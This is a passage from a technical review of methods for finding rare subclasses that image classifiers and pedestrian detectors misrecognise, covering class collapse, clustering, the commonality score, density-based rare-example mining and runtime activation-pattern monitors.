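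When Yang and colleagues looked at each group separately, they saw two distinct clusters that matched the original classes and were still visible after 1,000 epochs. To measure how much information the clusters contained, the researchers compressed the features to two dimensions and used a clustering program to divide each group in two. They used the resulting ten clusters as labels to train a linear classifier on the network's features. It identified the ten original classes on new images with about 93% accuracy, nearly as well as a network trained with all ten labels.

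This shows that low variation within a class can still carry precise information about subclasses, but not that a program would find an unknown subclass so easily. Yang and colleagues gave the clustering program the number of subclasses to look for, and in most pairs the two subclasses had little in common. An airplane and a dog look so different that a network may need different features to recognise them, even if they share a label.

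Natural subclasses were harder to separate. When the researchers trained the network on CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes, its features mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, although they separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the researchers instead merged the 100 subclasses into 20 random groups, the subclasses were much more clearly separated. People in reflective workwear probably resemble other pedestrians more than dogs resemble airplanes, so the result for CIFAR-100's broad classes is the better guide to them.

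Separation also depends on the type of network. The two clusters per label appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design, and were more pronounced under some training settings. Sohoni and colleagues similarly found that a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, separated the handwritten digits within a class much better than a network without such filters.

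*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) offers indirect support on a larger scale, from networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 2 to 64 broad groups. In most cases, these networks' features matched human judgements of similarity better than the features of a network trained on 1,000 classes, and they matched activity in the human visual cortex about equally well. A network that kept only the information its few labels required would be unlikely to do this. But similarity judgements across many kinds of object are weak evidence about how a network represents a small group within one class.

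Xue and colleagues agree with Yang and colleagues that the structure of the images shows up early in training and that the labels have more influence later. They disagree about how much of that structure survives, but their results are compatible because they used different losses and, for their main measurements, different kinds of subclass.

Neither study tested a rare subclass, so neither can show whether a network would keep one apart from the rest of its class. Xue and colleagues assume that all combinations of class and subclass are equally common, and both CIFAR collections contain equal numbers of each subclass. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, half of the images with a given label belonged to each subclass, so the network had thousands of examples from which to learn features for both. A subclass that makes up 2% of its class has much less influence on training. The network may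 never learn features that distinguish it, or may learn to recognise the individual training images without learning what they have in common. Features learned from common images might also be enough to set the rare ones apart.

### How well clusters match rare subclasses

Sohoni and colleagues tested their clustering procedure on datasets with known subclasses, some of them rare. The Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training images, which the classifier must label as land birds or water birds. In 95% of the images of each class, the background matches the bird, so the rare subclasses are water birds on land and land birds on water. The CelebA dataset has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, which the classifier must label as blond or not blond. Blond men are a rare subclass, making up only 6% of the blond people.

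The other two datasets were a set of handwritten digits and ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. In the digit task, the classifier had to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the researchers had removed 95% of the 8s. In ISIC, about half of the benign images show a brightly colored patch, which has nothing to do with the lesion but makes the image easy to classify.

For each subclass, Sohoni and colleagues took the cluster that matched it best. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that is in the cluster. A randomly chosen cluster would have a precision about equal to the subclass's share of its class.

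| Subclass | Share of class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, with features from a separately pretrained network | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

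The procedure reached these values in every training run, except for the digit 8 (80% of runs) and the biopsy group (70%).

The digit 8 is the best evidence that a rare subclass can form its own region. It made up about one in 80 images in its class but more than half of its cluster. In 60% of runs, the procedure also split the 7s in two, often separating those with a bar through the stem, a group that the researchers had not labeled and that the network classified less accurately. The lesion results are more precise, but those subclasses are not rare.

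The results for blond men are much weaker. Out of 1,000 blond people, 60 would be men. A cluster with a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.14 would contain about 53 of these men and about 324 women. The cluster was not clean even though the accuracy gap in this dataset was very large, with the network getting 95.7% of all images right but only 40.3% of the blond men.

The Waterbirds and CelebA clusters may not reflect separate regions. For these two datasets, Sohoni and colleagues clustered the images only by how far each lies on the right or wrong side of the decision boundary. They acknowledge that this amounts to picking out the images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. The approach works to some extent because the network often misclassifies the rare subclass, as the separability argument predicts, but images grouped this way need not have anything else in common.

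Mixed clusters also make accuracy on rare subclasses look better than it is. The worst cluster in CelebA had an accuracy of 56.7%, about 16 points above the true accuracy for blond men, because the women in it were easier to classify. Even so, Sohoni and colleagues found that retraining on such clusters could improve worst-subclass accuracy.

Sohoni and colleagues got a much better result on CelebA using features from another network, BiT, pretrained on a very large and varied collection of images. With these features, the best cluster would contain about 41 of the 60 blond men and only three women. This is probably because a network trained to recognise hair color has little need to represent a person's sex, while a general-purpose network represents many properties that no single task requires.

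Pretrained features are not always better. On the other three datasets, BiT's features produced worse clusters than the features of the network trained for the task, and the 8s never had a cluster of their own. The procedure could not determine in advance which features to use. It chose between options by silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. BiT's features scored lower on every dataset, so the procedure would have rejected them even on CelebA, where they produced better clusters. A small set of images with subclass labels could guide the choice, but someone would first have to identify the subclass.

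### Losses that preserve subclasses

Another approach is to change the training so that subclasses stay apart. *Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) adds a term to supervised contrastive learning that pushes images of the same class away from each other, but shows that this alone is not enough. Swapping the features of any two pedestrians would leave the loss unchanged, at least for a network flexible enough to produce any arrangement, so the features could be well spread out with people in reflective workwear scattered at random among the others.

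How well a network separates subclasses depends on the average distance of a subclass's images from the subclass's center, divided by the average distance of a class's images from the class's center. When this ratio is low, each subclass is compact compared with the whole class, and a simple classifier can tell the subclasses apart. To lower the ratio, Chen and colleagues added features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct an image from a short list of numbers. Similar images need similar lists, so an autoencoder tends to keep them together. Altering the training images slightly, for example by cropping them, has a similar effect.

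Researchers trained networks on broad labels, then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the subclasses from the networks' features. One version of CIFAR-100 had subclasses of unequal size.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 (2 classes, 10 subclasses) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, unequal subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive learning | 51.8% | 56.1% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive learning without labels | 77.6% | 60.5% | 56.4% |
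| Chen and colleagues' full method | 79.1% | 65.0% | 59.7% |

Training without labels preserved more information about the subclasses than training with broad labels, which supports the idea that labels can cause collapse. The three methods in the table scored 4.1 to 6.3 points lower when the subclasses were unequal in size. This suggests that imbalance makes subclasses harder to recover, but the figures are averages and do not show what happened to the rarest subclasses.

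Chen and colleagues report 56.1% for supervised contrastive learning on CIFAR-100, more than twice the 26.11% that Xue and colleagues report for the same type of training. Chen and colleagues added an ordinary classification loss and other measures against overfitting, and the severity of class collapse evidently depends a great deal on such details. In Xue and colleagues' own setup, adding a loss that ignores the labels raised subclass accuracy to 41.37%.

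Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out how much of this label-free loss is needed. They give it a weight α and the supervised loss a weight 1 − α. With m classes of equal size and many examples in each, the features with the lowest combined loss avoid collapse exactly when

α > m / (m − 1 + exp(m / ((m − 1)τ)))

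The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. With ten classes, the weight α must exceed 0.549 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.804 at a temperature of 0.9. At 0.1, a common choice, an α well below 0.001 is enough. Lee and colleagues criticise the term that Chen and colleagues used to spread out each class, because on its own it can place images of different classes closer together than images of the same class.

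Avoiding collapse in this sense does not guarantee that subclasses form clusters. In Lee and colleagues' optimal arrangement, all images of a class are equally far from each other, so two people in reflective workwear are no closer to each other than to any other pedestrian. Real networks can depart from this arrangement because similar images tend to get similar features, but the loss does not favor grouping them. The practical gains were also modest. On average across 11 other image collections, networks trained with a moderate α of 0.5 reached 69.06% accuracy, compared with 68.00% for the supervised loss alone and 63.06% for the label-free loss alone.

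Chen and colleagues also tested whether clustering their features would recover hidden subclasses. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100. On the skin lesions, their method scored 93.8 and Sohoni and colleagues' procedure scored 74.0. On CelebA, where the rare subclass is blond men, the scores were 24.8 and 24.2. The precision and recall that Sohoni and colleagues obtained for blond men with pretrained features correspond to an F1 score of about 79, so the choice of pretraining data mattered far more for this subclass than the choice of loss.

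## The commonality score

Clustering can find a rare subclass only if its members lie close together in a network's feature space. Another approach is to score each image on its own, by how closely it resembles the training images of its class, and have people inspect the images with the lowest scores. Paterson and colleagues proposed such a measure, the commonality score, in 2019 and revised their account of it in 2021. The score needs no subclass labels, and developers can use it on test images to learn what the training data lack, or on new images while the system is in use.

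### Counting active neurons

The features are the outputs of the neurons in the penultimate layer, but the score uses only whether each neuron is active. In many networks a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, so "active" means an output above zero. For an image x, αᵢ(x) is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 otherwise.

Once the network is trained, the developers run all the training images through it. For each neuron i and class j, they count the training images of class j that activate the neuron:

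cᵢⱼ = the sum of αᵢ(x) over all training images x with the label j

With n neurons in the layer and k classes, this gives a table of n × k counts, called the cumulative activation matrix. When the network assigns a new image x′ to class j, its score is

score(x′) = [α₁(x′)·c₁ⱼ + … + αₙ(x′)·cₙⱼ] / [c₁ⱼ + … + cₙⱼ]

The commonality score is the sum of the predicted class's counts for neurons that are active for the new image, divided by the sum of all the counts for that class.

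Suppose the layer has four neurons, which are active for 900, 800, 100 and 50 of 1,000 training pedestrians. The counts add up to 1,850.

| Active neurons | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1,700 / 1,850 | 0.92 |
| 1 only | 900 / 1,850 | 0.49 |
| 3 and 4 | 150 / 1,850 | 0.08 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1,800 / 1,850 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1,850 / 1,850 | 1.00 |

The method needs little computation. The developers build the table once, and scoring an image then takes one pass through a single column. The network that Paterson and colleagues used for cats and dogs has 512 neurons in this layer, so its table has only 1,024 entries.

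### What the formula leaves out

An image that activates all four neurons gets the highest possible score, even though it is unusual, because at most 50 of the 1,000 training images can have activated all four. Each active neuron adds its count to the numerator and no neuron subtracts from it, so activating more neurons never lowers the score.

A low score means that features common in the class are missing, not that uncommon ones are present. If a long reflective coat hides a road worker's legs, a neuron that responds to legs may stay inactive, and the score drops. If the legs are visible and the reflective stripes also activate a rarely used neuron, the score goes up. An image that activates few neurons for another reason, such as poor light, also gets a low score.

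Anomaly detection has the same problem. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that methods relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made of new features. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) improved the recognition of unknown classes by requiring familiar features to be present and unfamiliar ones to be absent before treating an input as known.

Counting inactive neurons too would be one way to repair the score. In the example, neuron 1 is active with a probability of 0.9, neuron 2 with 0.8, neuron 3 with 0.1 and neuron 4 with 0.05. If the neurons were independent, the probability that only the first two are active would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.62. The probability that all four are active would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0036, so the second image would now look very unusual.

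Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use on-off probabilities of this kind and cite the commonality score as a similar idea. For each class, they estimate how often each connection into a layer, rather than each neuron, makes a significant contribution, and then measure the distance between classes. For an InceptionV3 network trained on ImageNet, the average distance between classes was 0.365, compared with 0.012 for the same type of network trained on random labels and 0.008 for an untrained one. The distance fell to 0.064 for paintings, sketches and other stylised pictures of the same kinds of object. These results compare whole classes, so they don't show whether the approach would pick out a rare subclass within one.

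The commonality score also does not account for which neurons are active together. If two neurons are each active for half of the training images, they may always be active together or never. An image that activates both gets the same score either way, even if no training image activates both. Paterson and colleagues say they would like to add such interactions to the score.

The score records only whether each feature is "on" or "off", not how strong it is, so two images can have the same score even though the network predicts different probabilities for them. Many recent networks use smoother activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so developers would have to choose a cutoff between "on" and "off".

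Finally, the score depends on the predicted class. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the formula compares the image with the dogs in the training set. A cat that activates the usual dog neurons will score high, so the method gives no warning of this kind of error.

Scores for different classes are not directly comparable either. If the network classified all 1,000 pedestrians in the example correctly, their average score would be about 0.79. In a class whose images all activated the same neurons, every image would score 1. A single cutoff for all classes can therefore pick out many images from one class and few from another, even if both contain the same number of unusual images.

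### Whether low scores go with errors

The method assumes that rarity leads to errors, and Paterson and colleagues tested this separately. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, so that each class had five known subclasses. They then made one digit rare by discarding each of its images with 80% probability, and repeated this 30 times for every digit. All ten digits had higher error rates when they were rare, with increases ranging from 1.6 times for 0 to 5.1 times for 9.

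The experiment measured only errors, not commonality scores. It would have been an ideal test of the score, because the researchers knew which images belonged to the rare subclass and could have checked how many scored low.

The researchers tested the score on two other networks, both small by current standards. One recognises handwritten digits from MNIST and was 99.13% accurate. The other distinguishes cats from dogs in photographs from an online competition and was 89.46% accurate. The researchers scored every test image and looked at the outliers, the images with unusually low scores. They later applied a similar cutoff to 6,934 new photographs of cats and dogs.

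| Images | Low scores | Errors among them | Error rate among them | Error rate overall | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test | 356 of 10,000 | 40 | 11.2% | 0.87% | 46% |
| Cats and dogs, test | 190 of 4,989 | 33 or 39 | 17.4% or 20.5% | 10.5% | 6% or 7% |
| Cats and dogs, new images | 247 of 6,934 | 42 | 17.0% | about 10.5% | about 6% |

On MNIST, low scores are strongly associated with errors. The 356 low-scoring digits made up less than 4% of the test images but accounted for almost half of the errors, although the network still classified 316 of the 356 correctly. The error rate among the remaining images was only about 0.5%. Across ten groups of 1,000 test images sorted by score, errors became less frequent as the score rose.

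The association is much weaker for cats and dogs, and the reported figures do not agree. Paterson and colleagues give the error rate among the 190 outliers as 0.2053, which is 39 errors, but they later report errors on 19 cats and 14 dogs, which makes 33. The rate for the new images is closer to the lower figure. Both counts are well above the 20 errors expected in 190 randomly chosen images.

Low scores were a much clearer sign of misclassification for dogs than for cats, but the researchers looked for a rare subclass only among the cats. Of the 190 low-scoring outliers, 144 were cats and 46 were dogs, and the network misclassified 13% of these cats and 30% of these dogs. If about half of the test images show cats, the error rates for all cats and all dogs were about 9% and 12%. At the overall rate for cats, about 13 errors would be expected among the 144 outliers. The network made 19, a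 difference that chance could explain.

### What people saw in the low-scoring images

People have to compare the lowest-scoring images of a class with the highest-scoring ones to work out what is unusual about them, because the score doesn't show this. Paterson and colleagues chose the digits 4 and 7 at random and took the 25 test images of each with the lowest scores and the 25 with the highest. They did the same for cats, using only images that the network had classified correctly.

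About 20 volunteers from their computer science department, in nine groups, then described what they saw in the low-scoring images but not in the high-scoring ones. The volunteers knew that the low-scoring images were rare and that their answers should help the researchers gather more of them.

| Images | Feature of the low-scoring images | Groups that named it | Share of the class in the training data |
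|---|---|---|---|
| Fours | Closed, triangular top | 8 of 9 | 6% |
| Sevens | Horizontal bar through the stem | 6 of 9 | 13% |
| Cats | Light color | 6 of 9 | Under 10% |

The shares in the last column come from a check of the training images and are the best evidence that the method works as intended. Nobody had labeled these three features, and all of them turned out to be uncommon. Eight of the 25 lowest-scoring fours were triangular, whereas a random 25 would contain one or two. Sohoni and colleagues' clustering procedure also often picked out the barred sevens.

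However, the comparison was not blind. People who know that one set of pictures is rare will probably find some difference between it and another set, and no group compared two random sets to show how often this happens. The volunteers also named many other features, including thick strokes, strange poses, cats not looking at the camera and light backgrounds. The light backgrounds make the main finding about cats ambiguous, because the unusual feature could be a light coat, a light background or the low contrast between them.

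The volunteers identified rare subclasses, but their answers don't show whether the network fails on them. The network had correctly classified all the cats they saw. Paterson and colleagues report no error rate for triangular fours, barred sevens or light-colored cats, although they could have calculated one by labeling the test images for these features.

### Whether the errors alone would have been enough

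Paterson and colleagues give two reasons for using the score instead of simply inspecting the images the network gets wrong, which developers can already identify from a labeled test set. First, there can be hundreds of errors, and more in a larger test set, whereas the score ranks the images so that people can look at as few as they like. Second, when the researchers compared a random sample of 25 misclassified cats with 25 correctly classified ones, neither light color nor anything else clearly stood out. They conclude that the score is necessary for finding rare subclasses in these data.

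This shows that the score can reveal something a small sample of errors does not. But the comparison favors the score, because using the score means contrasting images from the two ends of a ranking, while the alternative contrasts two random samples. It would have been fairer to rank the errors too, for instance by the network's confidence in the wrong answer. Also, the researchers themselves judged the misclassified cats, whereas independent volunteers judged the low-scoring ones.

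Suppose that light-colored cats make up 10% of all cats and that the network gets them wrong twice as often as the average cat. They would then account for 20% of the errors, or five of the 25 images in the sample, compared with two or three of 25 cats in general. People could easily overlook such a difference, and they would also see none if the network were no worse on light-colored cats than on others. The absence of light-colored cats from the sample of errors is therefore compatible with either a real weakness or no weakness at all.

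### Adding the missing images

After people name a feature, the developers add training images that show it, retrain the network and recalculate the scores. They repeat this until the low-scoring images no longer share a feature worth acting on.

When Paterson and colleagues added triangular fours to the digit training data, the number of these among the 25 lowest-scoring fours fell from eight to four, and one appeared among the 25 highest. Adding 1,000 barred sevens had no such effect, even though about a quarter of the training sevens must then have had a bar. The ranking of barred sevens changed only after the researchers had added 4,000, which brought the share to about 48%. Fewer then appeared among the lowest scores, and two appeared among the highest.

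A low score does not always indicate rarity, because a subclass that makes up a quarter of its class can still score low. As long as most sevens have no bar, the neurons that respond to plain sevens have the highest counts in the formula, and a barred seven that does not activate them will score low. Developers who kept adding images until the low scores disappeared could collect far more images than the network needs for accurate predictions.

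For the cats, the researchers searched the internet for "white cat", collected 1,000 pictures, and removed the unsuitable ones by hand. They added the remaining 705 to the 25,000 training images and trained a new network with the same design and settings.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 89.46% | 90.30% |
| Misclassified cats | 224 | 222 |
| Misclassified dogs | 302 | 262 |
| All errors | 526 | 484 |
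| Outliers with low scores | 190 | 10 |

Errors fell by 8%, but almost none of the improvement was on cats. Paterson and colleagues reply that this is expected with two classes, because improving the specificity of one class necessarily improves the accuracy of both. Specificity for cats is the share of other animals that the network does not call cats, which in a test with only cats and dogs is the share of dogs it gets right. They have therefore restated the result without explaining why pictures of white cats helped the network recognise dogs but not cats.

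The original network may have used a dark coat as a cue for cats and so misclassified some dark dogs as cats. Adding pictures of white cats would have weakened that cue, but the experiment can't confirm this explanation. It has no control in which the researchers added 705 cats of any color, so the gain may come from having more pictures, or from the greater variety of pictures on the internet. The experiment also compares only two networks, and even networks trained on the same data can make different numbers of errors because training involves chance.

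Among the outlier cats, those with unusually low scores, the first network misclassified 19. The new one got nine of these right but misclassified two that the first had recognised, leaving 12 errors. This is encouraging, but nine corrections and two new errors could still be due to chance. Total errors on cats fell by only two, so the new network must have made five more errors on the other cats. All 14 misclassified outlier dogs stayed misclassified, so the whole improvement on dogs came from images without unusually low scores.

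With the new network, the number of outliers fell from 190 to 10, a drop of 95%, while the number of errors fell by 8%. The lowest-scoring cats were no longer mostly light-colored, and many were now patterned cats on brown backgrounds. But the new network has different features and its own table of counts, so a score of 0.6 from one network does not mean the same as a score of 0.6 from the other, and the drop in outliers does not prove that the problem has been solved.

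### Flagging images in use

Once a system is in use there are no labels to compare its predictions with, but the score does not need any. Paterson and colleagues propose a threshold below which the system should ask for a second opinion, from a person or from a slower and more expensive classifier. They calculate it with a rule for detecting outliers known as Tukey's fences:

τ = Q₁ − k·(Q₃ − Q₁)

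A quarter of the training images score below Q₁ and a quarter score above Q₃. The constant k is usually 1.5, and a smaller value flags more images. If Q₁ were 0.75 and Q₃ were 0.85, the threshold would be 0.75 − 1.5 × 0.10, or 0.60. The rule needs no examples of errors or rare subclasses, but this also means it is not adjusted to any particular error rate.

For the original cat and dog network, the threshold was 0.5151. Of the 6,934 new images, 247 scored below it, and the researchers found 42 errors among these by hand. At the network's usual error rate, 247 random images would contain about 26 errors, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the score, a person would have to check about 398 images to find 42 errors, so the score reduces the work by more than a third.

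Second opinions on the low-scoring cat and dog images would have little effect on the overall error rate, though. If the usual error rate applies to all 6,934 images, the network made about 731 errors. Second opinions that were always right would correct 42 of them and lower the error rate from 10.5% to 9.9%. Paterson and colleagues write that second opinions on low-scoring images significantly reduce the number of errors. This is true for the digits, where checking the 356 outliers would have corrected 40 of 87 errors, but not for the cats and dogs.

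The difference may arise because the two networks make different kinds of error. A network that gets more than 99% of images right has probably learned the ordinary cases, so its remaining errors are mostly on odd-looking images. The cat and dog network also got many ordinary images wrong, and these have normal scores. Unusual images can also be easy to classify, as 205 of the 247 were. That is why Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, in *SENA*, compare activations with those recorded in training to flag wrong predictions, whether or not the image is unfamiliar.

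The experiment also does not show whether the score adds any information to the probability the network already outputs with each prediction. Checking the 247 images with the lowest probabilities might have revealed more errors or fewer. Paterson and colleagues leave a systematic comparison with other techniques to future work.

### From digits and cats to pedestrians

Later papers on driving mention the score but do not test it. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with the paper's own method, which compares batches of inputs with the training data without access to the network's internals. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) requires that no relevant class or feature be underrepresented in the training data, and lists the commonality score as one way to detect and reduce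 such gaps.

Gauerhof and colleagues also found a gap that the commonality score could not have revealed. They considered who uses British crossings and noticed that the public collection of street videos they were examining contained nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket, both of which are common there. The score ranks only the images that developers have, so a group missing from both the training and the test data never appears among the low scores.

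The score is also harder to apply to pedestrian detection. A classifier gives an answer for every image, which the formula can score, but a detector that misses a person reports no bounding box there, so there is no prediction to score. To cover missed pedestrians, developers would also have to score the candidate regions that the detector rejected as background, using the counts for "pedestrian" as well as those for "background". Most regions without a person would then score low too, and someone would still have to pick out the few that contained a missed pedestrian.

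## Other measures of unfamiliarity and their use as warnings

The commonality score adds up neurons one at a time, so it cannot detect an unusual combination of common features. A density estimate can detect such combinations because it measures how closely the training objects lie around a given point in feature space. An object in a sparse region counts as rare even if each of its features is common.

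In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, used density to decide which objects people should label. Their detector used data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of points. They wanted to find objects such as oddly shaped vehicles and pedestrians in Halloween costumes, which are labeled the same as other vehicles and pedestrians.

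### A density for each object

The detector turns the point cloud into a grid of features that shows the scene from above. For each detected object, Jiang and colleagues take the highest value of each feature in the part of the grid inside the predicted box. They compress these values to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which objects differ most, and then rescale the ten numbers to have the same spread.

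They then estimate the density of these ten numbers with a normalising flow, a network that turns each list x into another list z = f(x) through a series of reversible steps. Training adjusts the steps until the z values of the training objects follow a simple bell-shaped distribution, whose density is easy to calculate. The density of the original list follows from the change-of-variables formula:

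log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The second term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. In this term, dz/dx is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a small volume around x. The rareness score is −log p(x), so rarer objects score higher.

Suppose a single feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The flow then only needs to halve each value, so z = x/2 and the correction is log(1/2), or −0.69. An object at x = 0 has a rareness of 0.92 + 0.69 = 1.61. At x = 6, z is 3 and the rareness is 5.42 + 0.69 = 6.11.

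In earlier work, flows applied directly to pixels often gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the flows' focus on local pixel patterns, and report that flows work much better on features from a trained network. But the flow can then use only the differences that the detector's features preserve.

### Rare vehicles and hard vehicles

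A detector can also fail on objects that are common but hard to see. A car almost hidden behind a truck reflects only a few laser points, and labeling more such cars does not supply the missing points. Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish rare objects, for which the detector lacks training examples, from hard ones, whose data are ambiguous.

To test the distinction, they gave a detector human labels for 10% of Waymo's public training recordings and treated the rest as unlabeled. Each selection method then chose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of the remainder, for people to label. A track is one object followed through a recording. They used vehicles over seven metres in size, about 4% of all vehicles, as a stand-in for rare ones.

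One method used disagreement among five detectors that differed only in their random starting values. A variant discarded hard objects, defined as those more than 50 metres away or with 200 or fewer laser points.

| Selection method | Large vehicles among the chosen tracks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.60% | 33 |
| Disagreement between detectors | 13.72% | 174 |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.61% | 312 |
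| Low density | 30.60% | 388 |
| Low density, without hard objects | 31.86% | 404 |

Removing hard objects nearly doubled the yield of the disagreement method, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about objects that were merely hard to see. But the filter itself favors large vehicles, because a truck reflects more laser points than a car at the same distance. Selecting by low density alone, without the filter, found twelve times as many large vehicles as random selection, so that result is better evidence.

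Jiang and colleagues also used the correct labels to select the tracks on which the detector was most wrong or least confident. Adding these to the training data did not help with large vehicles. This fits Paterson and colleagues' finding that a sample of misclassified cats had no obvious feature in common. The result suggests that more labels are the wrong remedy for hard objects, though these objects still matter for safety because a car can hit a half-hidden pedestrian.

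Labeling the rare tracks improved average precision, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector reports, over all confidence thresholds. On large vehicles, a detector trained with 10% human labels and automatic labels for the rest scored 43.6 out of 100. Adding human labels for another 3% of tracks, chosen by rareness, raised the score to 57.1, a relative gain of 31%. A detector trained with human labels for everything scored 60.2, and labeling 6% of the tracks instead of 3% matched that score.

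Size is a convenient proxy for rarity because it is easy to measure and most vehicles are under seven metres, but objects can be unusual in other ways. The rarest objects by density also included a motorcycle underneath a trailer, a truck's loading ramp and some boxes that labelers had drawn incorrectly. The figures for large vehicles do not show how well the method finds rare subclasses that cannot be defined by size.

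Jiang and colleagues had no equivalent of size for pedestrians, so they tested the detector on the 5% that the flow rated rarest. A detector trained with all the human labels had an average precision of 75.7 on pedestrians overall and 11.1 on this group. One trained with labels for 10% of the recordings and 10% of the remaining pedestrian tracks scored 6.0 on the rarest group when the method chose the tracks and 3.8 when they were chosen at random. Low density is clearly associated with poor detection here, but the gain over random choice is small, and the same kind of rarity score determined both the extra training data and the test group. If the rarest pedestrians include labeling errors, as the rarest vehicles did, those errors also account for some of the low score.

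### Activation patterns as warnings

When a rareness score selects an ordinary object for labeling, it wastes a little of someone's time. A false alarm from a run-time monitor can make a car brake unnecessarily, and if the monitor misses a failure, the car may keep driving towards someone it has not detected. A run-time monitor therefore has to separate failures from successes much more reliably than a tool for choosing training data.

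Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed a monitor based on which neurons are active together. After training, it stores the pattern of active and inactive neurons in one layer for every training image that the network classifies correctly, separately for each class. It also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting set the network's comfort zone. The monitor issues a warning if a new image produces a pattern outside the comfort zone of its predicted class.

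Comparing an image's activation pattern with stored patterns avoids one flaw of the commonality score, which is highest for an image that activates every neuron. If the nearest stored pattern has only two of four neurons active, such an image differs from it in two places, so a monitor with γ = 1 would issue a warning.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs, where it covered only the stop sign.

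| Test | γ | Images with a warning | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A larger γ makes warnings rarer and more often justified, but it also misses more errors. The digit network misclassified 1.19% of the images, and the warnings covered about 69% of these errors at γ = 0 but only 16% at γ = 2. The trade-off looks better for stop signs, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 240 images. If the test was that size, γ = 0 gave 79 warnings, eight of them justified, and γ = 3 gave 11 warnings, six of them justified.

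*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a simpler variant that stores only each neuron's lowest and highest values from training. A single extreme training image therefore widens the accepted range for every later image.

### Rare subclasses inside the training distribution

Cheng and colleagues point out that a warning from their monitor always means that the pattern is new. However, the absence of a warning is little evidence that the network recognises a rare subclass, because the comfort zone treats a pattern from one training image the same as a pattern from thousands. Networks usually classify nearly all their training images correctly, and the traffic-sign network got 99.98% of them right. So if the training data contain even a few people in reflective workwear, their patterns are almost certainly in the comfort zone, even if the network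 fails to recognise other people dressed like them.

Distance-based monitors have a similar problem. A common type measures the distance from a new image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image. If the training data contains 20 images of people in reflective workwear and k = 5, a new image of someone in such clothing may have five close neighbors from that group and so look familiar. With k = 50, the fiftieth neighbor must come from outside the group, so the distance may be large enough to trigger a warning. Developers who don't know the subclass exists can't choose k based on its size.

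Another type of measure uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features lie from the mean of the nearest class and gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. People in reflective workwear belong to the class "pedestrian" and so add to this variation. The distance in their direction shrinks more if the group is larger or further from other pedestrians.

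Sometimes a network's features don't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, because training had never required the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A rare subclass could be even harder to detect, because training rewards the network for giving members of the subclass the same answer as the rest of the class.

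Li and colleagues argue that no choice of distance can solve this, and that density estimates have a further flaw. Suppose one feature has mean 0 for familiar inputs and mean 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Values of −2 and 2 are equally improbable among familiar inputs, so a perfect density estimate gives them the same score. But a value of 2 is about 7.4 times as probable among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, while for −2 the ratio is about 0.0025. To distinguish the two values, a monitor needs information about the unfamiliar inputs. In their experiments, flows that fitted photographs of faces better were not consistently better at detecting other kinds of image.

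This criticism concerns inputs from outside the training distribution, and Jiang and colleagues' results are compatible with it. Low density can be a good way to find candidates for labeling even if it is a poor test of whether the detector will miss a particular object.

### What happens when a classifier abstains

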